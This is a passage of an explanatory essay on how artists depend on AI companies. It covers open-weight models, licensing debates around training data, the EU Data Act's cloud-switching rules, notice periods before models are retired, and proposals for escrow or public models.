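Running a model also takes skill. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) found that open models lagged behind closed ones in interfaces for people without technical training, and that large companies can absorb the overheads of open software more easily. ComfyUI has since added a way to share a finished workflow as an app that needs no installation. An artist can now use a workflow built by a more technical friend, but will depend on that friend instead of a company if they can't repair it themselves.

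### Does a way out improve an artist's bargaining position?

Woodbridge and O'Hare call open-source tools "materially viable" for artists who don't want one company's prices or policies to determine how they work. Their studio, DreamLab, built significant parts of its production system on such tools for this reason. The viability of these tools does not show that artists who can run open models will get better terms from the companies.

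For most artists, this is true only in a limited sense. Suno doesn't negotiate with a $10 subscriber, even one who has another model at home. But that subscriber can leave more easily, and so will put up with less. If enough customers can leave easily, the company has a reason to treat all its customers better, including those without another model. A studio with 50 subscriptions may be able to ask for a discount directly.

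Owning the tool might help more in dealings with clients. An illustrator who runs a model on their own computer can promise that a publisher's unreleased characters will never reach an AI company's servers. But that doesn't help an employee whose manager has chosen the software. Even large companies may decide that independence costs too much. According to Woodbridge and O'Hare, the publisher of *Grand Theft Auto VI* laid off its own AI team in April 2026 in favour of ready-made tools.

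### Would compulsory licences help artists or large companies?

Many artists instead want the right to refuse or charge companies that want to train on their work. Open-weight models don't give them this right. If a model's maker trained on their work without consent, being able to download the model doesn't change that.

The British government received 11,514 responses to a consultation on copyright and AI. Of the roughly 10,100 people and organisations who answered through its online form, 88% said AI companies should need a licence in every case, according to Woodbridge and O'Hare. Only 3% supported the government's preferred plan, under which companies could train on a work unless its owner opted out. People who answer a consultation usually have strong views, so these figures don't represent all British artists.

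The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, argued in an early essay on AI art that requiring AI developers to license the work they train on would hurt the artists it is meant to protect. In the short term, AI tools might disappear or get worse, which would reduce the pressure on artists' pay. But EFF expected the pressure to return, because a few large companies commission much of the paid work in fields such as comics and stock photography. These companies could use their standard contracts to take the training rights, as some game companies had already done with voice actors. They would then have the data to build models that replace their illustrators, while small developers and hobbyists couldn't afford to build any.

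The size of the training sets makes this a serious objection. Stable Diffusion's training set listed five billion images. At one cent each, licences would cost the developer $50 million, and an illustrator with 500 pictures in the set would receive $5. At a dollar each, the illustrator would receive $500, but the developer would owe $5 billion. A price high enough to matter to artists could therefore end the development of new open-weight models of this kind.

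However, developers may not need five billion images. CommonCanvas, which Abuzuraiq and Pasquier suggest for artists with ethical doubts, is a group of open models trained on about 70 million images that their makers had released under Creative Commons licences. In 2024 its developers reported that people rated its largest model about as highly as Stable Diffusion 2, which was already old by then. The result still suggests that a small team can build a usable generator without taking work from people who never agreed to share it. However, some photographers who chose such a licence years ago may not have expected their work to be used to train AI.

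Suno's licensed models partly support EFF's prediction, since the labels decide how much of their share goes to musicians. But musicians who own their recordings can refuse a bad offer, and without that right they would have nothing to sell. EFF makes a good case that consent alone won't get artists paid. That case is a less convincing argument against requiring consent, because large companies also dominated AI when they trained on artists' work for free.

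EFF preferred the approach of the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union. The Guild proposed that AI text could not count as source material or replace a writer, so a studio that used an AI script would have no credited author and, in the union's view, no copyright. The agreement that ended the 2023 strike included much of this. Under it, AI can't be credited as a writer and studios can't force writers to use it. A union can win such terms because it negotiates for everyone at once, so studios can't press each writer to sign them away. Most illustrators are freelancers, who in the United States risk breaking competition law if they agree on prices.

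### What the EU Data Act covers

The European Union's Data Act has regulated how customers change cloud providers since 12 September 2025. Under the articles reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI*, providers can require no more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. The provider then normally has 30 days to help move the data, and must keep it available for at least another 30 days. From 12 January 2027, providers can't charge for the move. They can still charge a penalty for ending a contract early if they state it clearly beforehand, so the Act doesn't abolish cancellation fees like Adobe's.

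The European Commission's *FAQ Data Act versione 1.4 22 gennaio 2026* (2026) explains that customers can take their inputs to a service and its outputs, along with data about how they used it. For a songwriter, this would mean lyrics, uploads, finished songs and probably the history of prompts. They can't take the provider's trade secrets or intellectual property, and the old provider doesn't have to rebuild the service elsewhere.

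It is unclear whether these rules cover generative AI tools. They apply to services that give customers flexible computing resources on demand. The Commission distinguishes this from only using a function that such a service makes possible, such as listening to music. In *The EU Data Act and Generative AI*, Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, concludes that a pay-per-use programming interface is hard to exclude, at least when businesses buy it. Consumer chatbots are probably not covered, because their users pay for answers rather than computing power. Business versions that let customers manage workspaces and run fine-tuned models fall between these two cases.

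By this reasoning, a studio that built Sora into its own software would probably have rights under the Act, while someone who made clips in the app would probably not. Udio subscribers are a harder case because they pay for songs, which resembles streaming, but also write the lyrics and direct the result. If the Act did apply to them, Udio subscribers would have had weeks instead of 48 hours to collect their work. The Commission's guidance isn't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to decide which users the Act covers.

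Even a customer whom the Act fully protects can't demand the model. Gauci finds nothing in the Act that gives customers access to weights or training data. A customer might have a better claim to an adapter trained on their own drawings, but it would be of little use without the base model's weights, *W*, which it adjusts.

EU hobbyists may sometimes have stronger rights than professionals. The Data Act leaves in place a 2019 directive on digital content, which protects people who buy a service for private use. If a company's change to the service harms them more than slightly, they can usually end the contract without a fee and then ask for the content they created with it. An illustrator who uses the same app for paid work isn't a consumer under that directive.

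The Data Act gives professionals some protection by banning unfair contract terms between businesses. The ban covers terms on data access and use that one side has imposed and that grossly depart from good commercial practice. A freelancer could invoke it against a permanent licence to their uploaded sketches, but the company would reply that its competitors ask for the same licence.

### Notice before a model closes

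The Data Act lets customers leave but doesn't require a company to keep a model running. How much notice they get before a model is retired therefore depends mostly on what companies promise. *When the Model Retires* (2026) reports that OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised versions and as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises at least 60 days.

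These promises don't necessarily cover people who use an app. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) examines the campaign to keep GPT-4o, which OpenAI finally removed from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. A novelist who liked its style couldn't have fully recovered it by moving to the programming interface, because the last fixed copy there dated from November 2024 and OpenAI had changed the ChatGPT version since then. The 61,846 posts Wu collected came from people who used the campaign's hashtag, so they can't be used to estimate how many users minded the removal.

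Six months would be enough to finish many projects but not the longest ones. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) analyses 22 models that three providers retired. Half lasted less than about 16 months from release, and 17 lasted less than two years. A graphic novelist who needs two years would probably lose access to the model before finishing, even if they started on the day it came out.

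Companies can also change a service without retiring a model. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine AI providers on how openly they handle changes, and the average was 44% of the possible points. All nine gave their models dated or numbered names, but only two published a list showing which version a general name currently referred to. Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring companies to disclose changes in what a system can do, drift in its behaviour, and changes to the components around the model. The last requirement would help artists most, because a new filter or hidden instruction can spoil a prompt that used to work, even if the model's weights are the same.

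### Access to retired models

Storing an old model is cheap, but letting people use it costs more because a company has to reserve computers for it. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, which would make later access possible but doesn't guarantee it. The EU's AI Act requires some companies to keep documents and logs for years, but as *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* points out, it doesn't require them to keep the model itself usable.

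A law could require companies to offer old models for a fee during a fixed period. It could also require escrow, which business customers already use for ordinary software. The supplier deposits its code with a third party, who releases it if the supplier closes. A similar arrangement for model weights could help artists, but companies would object that it gives away their most valuable secret. Releasing the weights would also let people remove the filters that prevent sexual images of real people.

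The reason for closing a model matters too. OpenAI closed Sora mainly to save computing power, so directors with unfinished films could have kept using it through an archive if they covered the cost. Suno retired its old models under a settlement over music that Warner said Suno had used without permission. A right to keep using v5.5 would have helped one musician finish an album but harmed others whose recordings had been used to train the model. A law granting this right would probably need an exception for infringing models, which would exclude some of the cases artists care about most.

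### Models that artists and public bodies control

Some artists have avoided this conflict by asking permission first. For *The Call*, shown at the Serpentine in 2024, Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst recorded 15 British community choirs singing music written for training AI. The project also tested a trust through which the singers could make joint decisions about their recordings. Gallery visitors could sing with the resulting models. These models don't replace a general song generator, but the singers knew what they were contributing to and had a say in its use.

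Public institutions can build larger models. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with up to 70 billion weights. They published the weights and details of the training data, which excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI training. A novelist can run the smaller version on a good home computer, though commercial chatbots write better. If public funding ended, writers who had already downloaded Apertus could keep using it.
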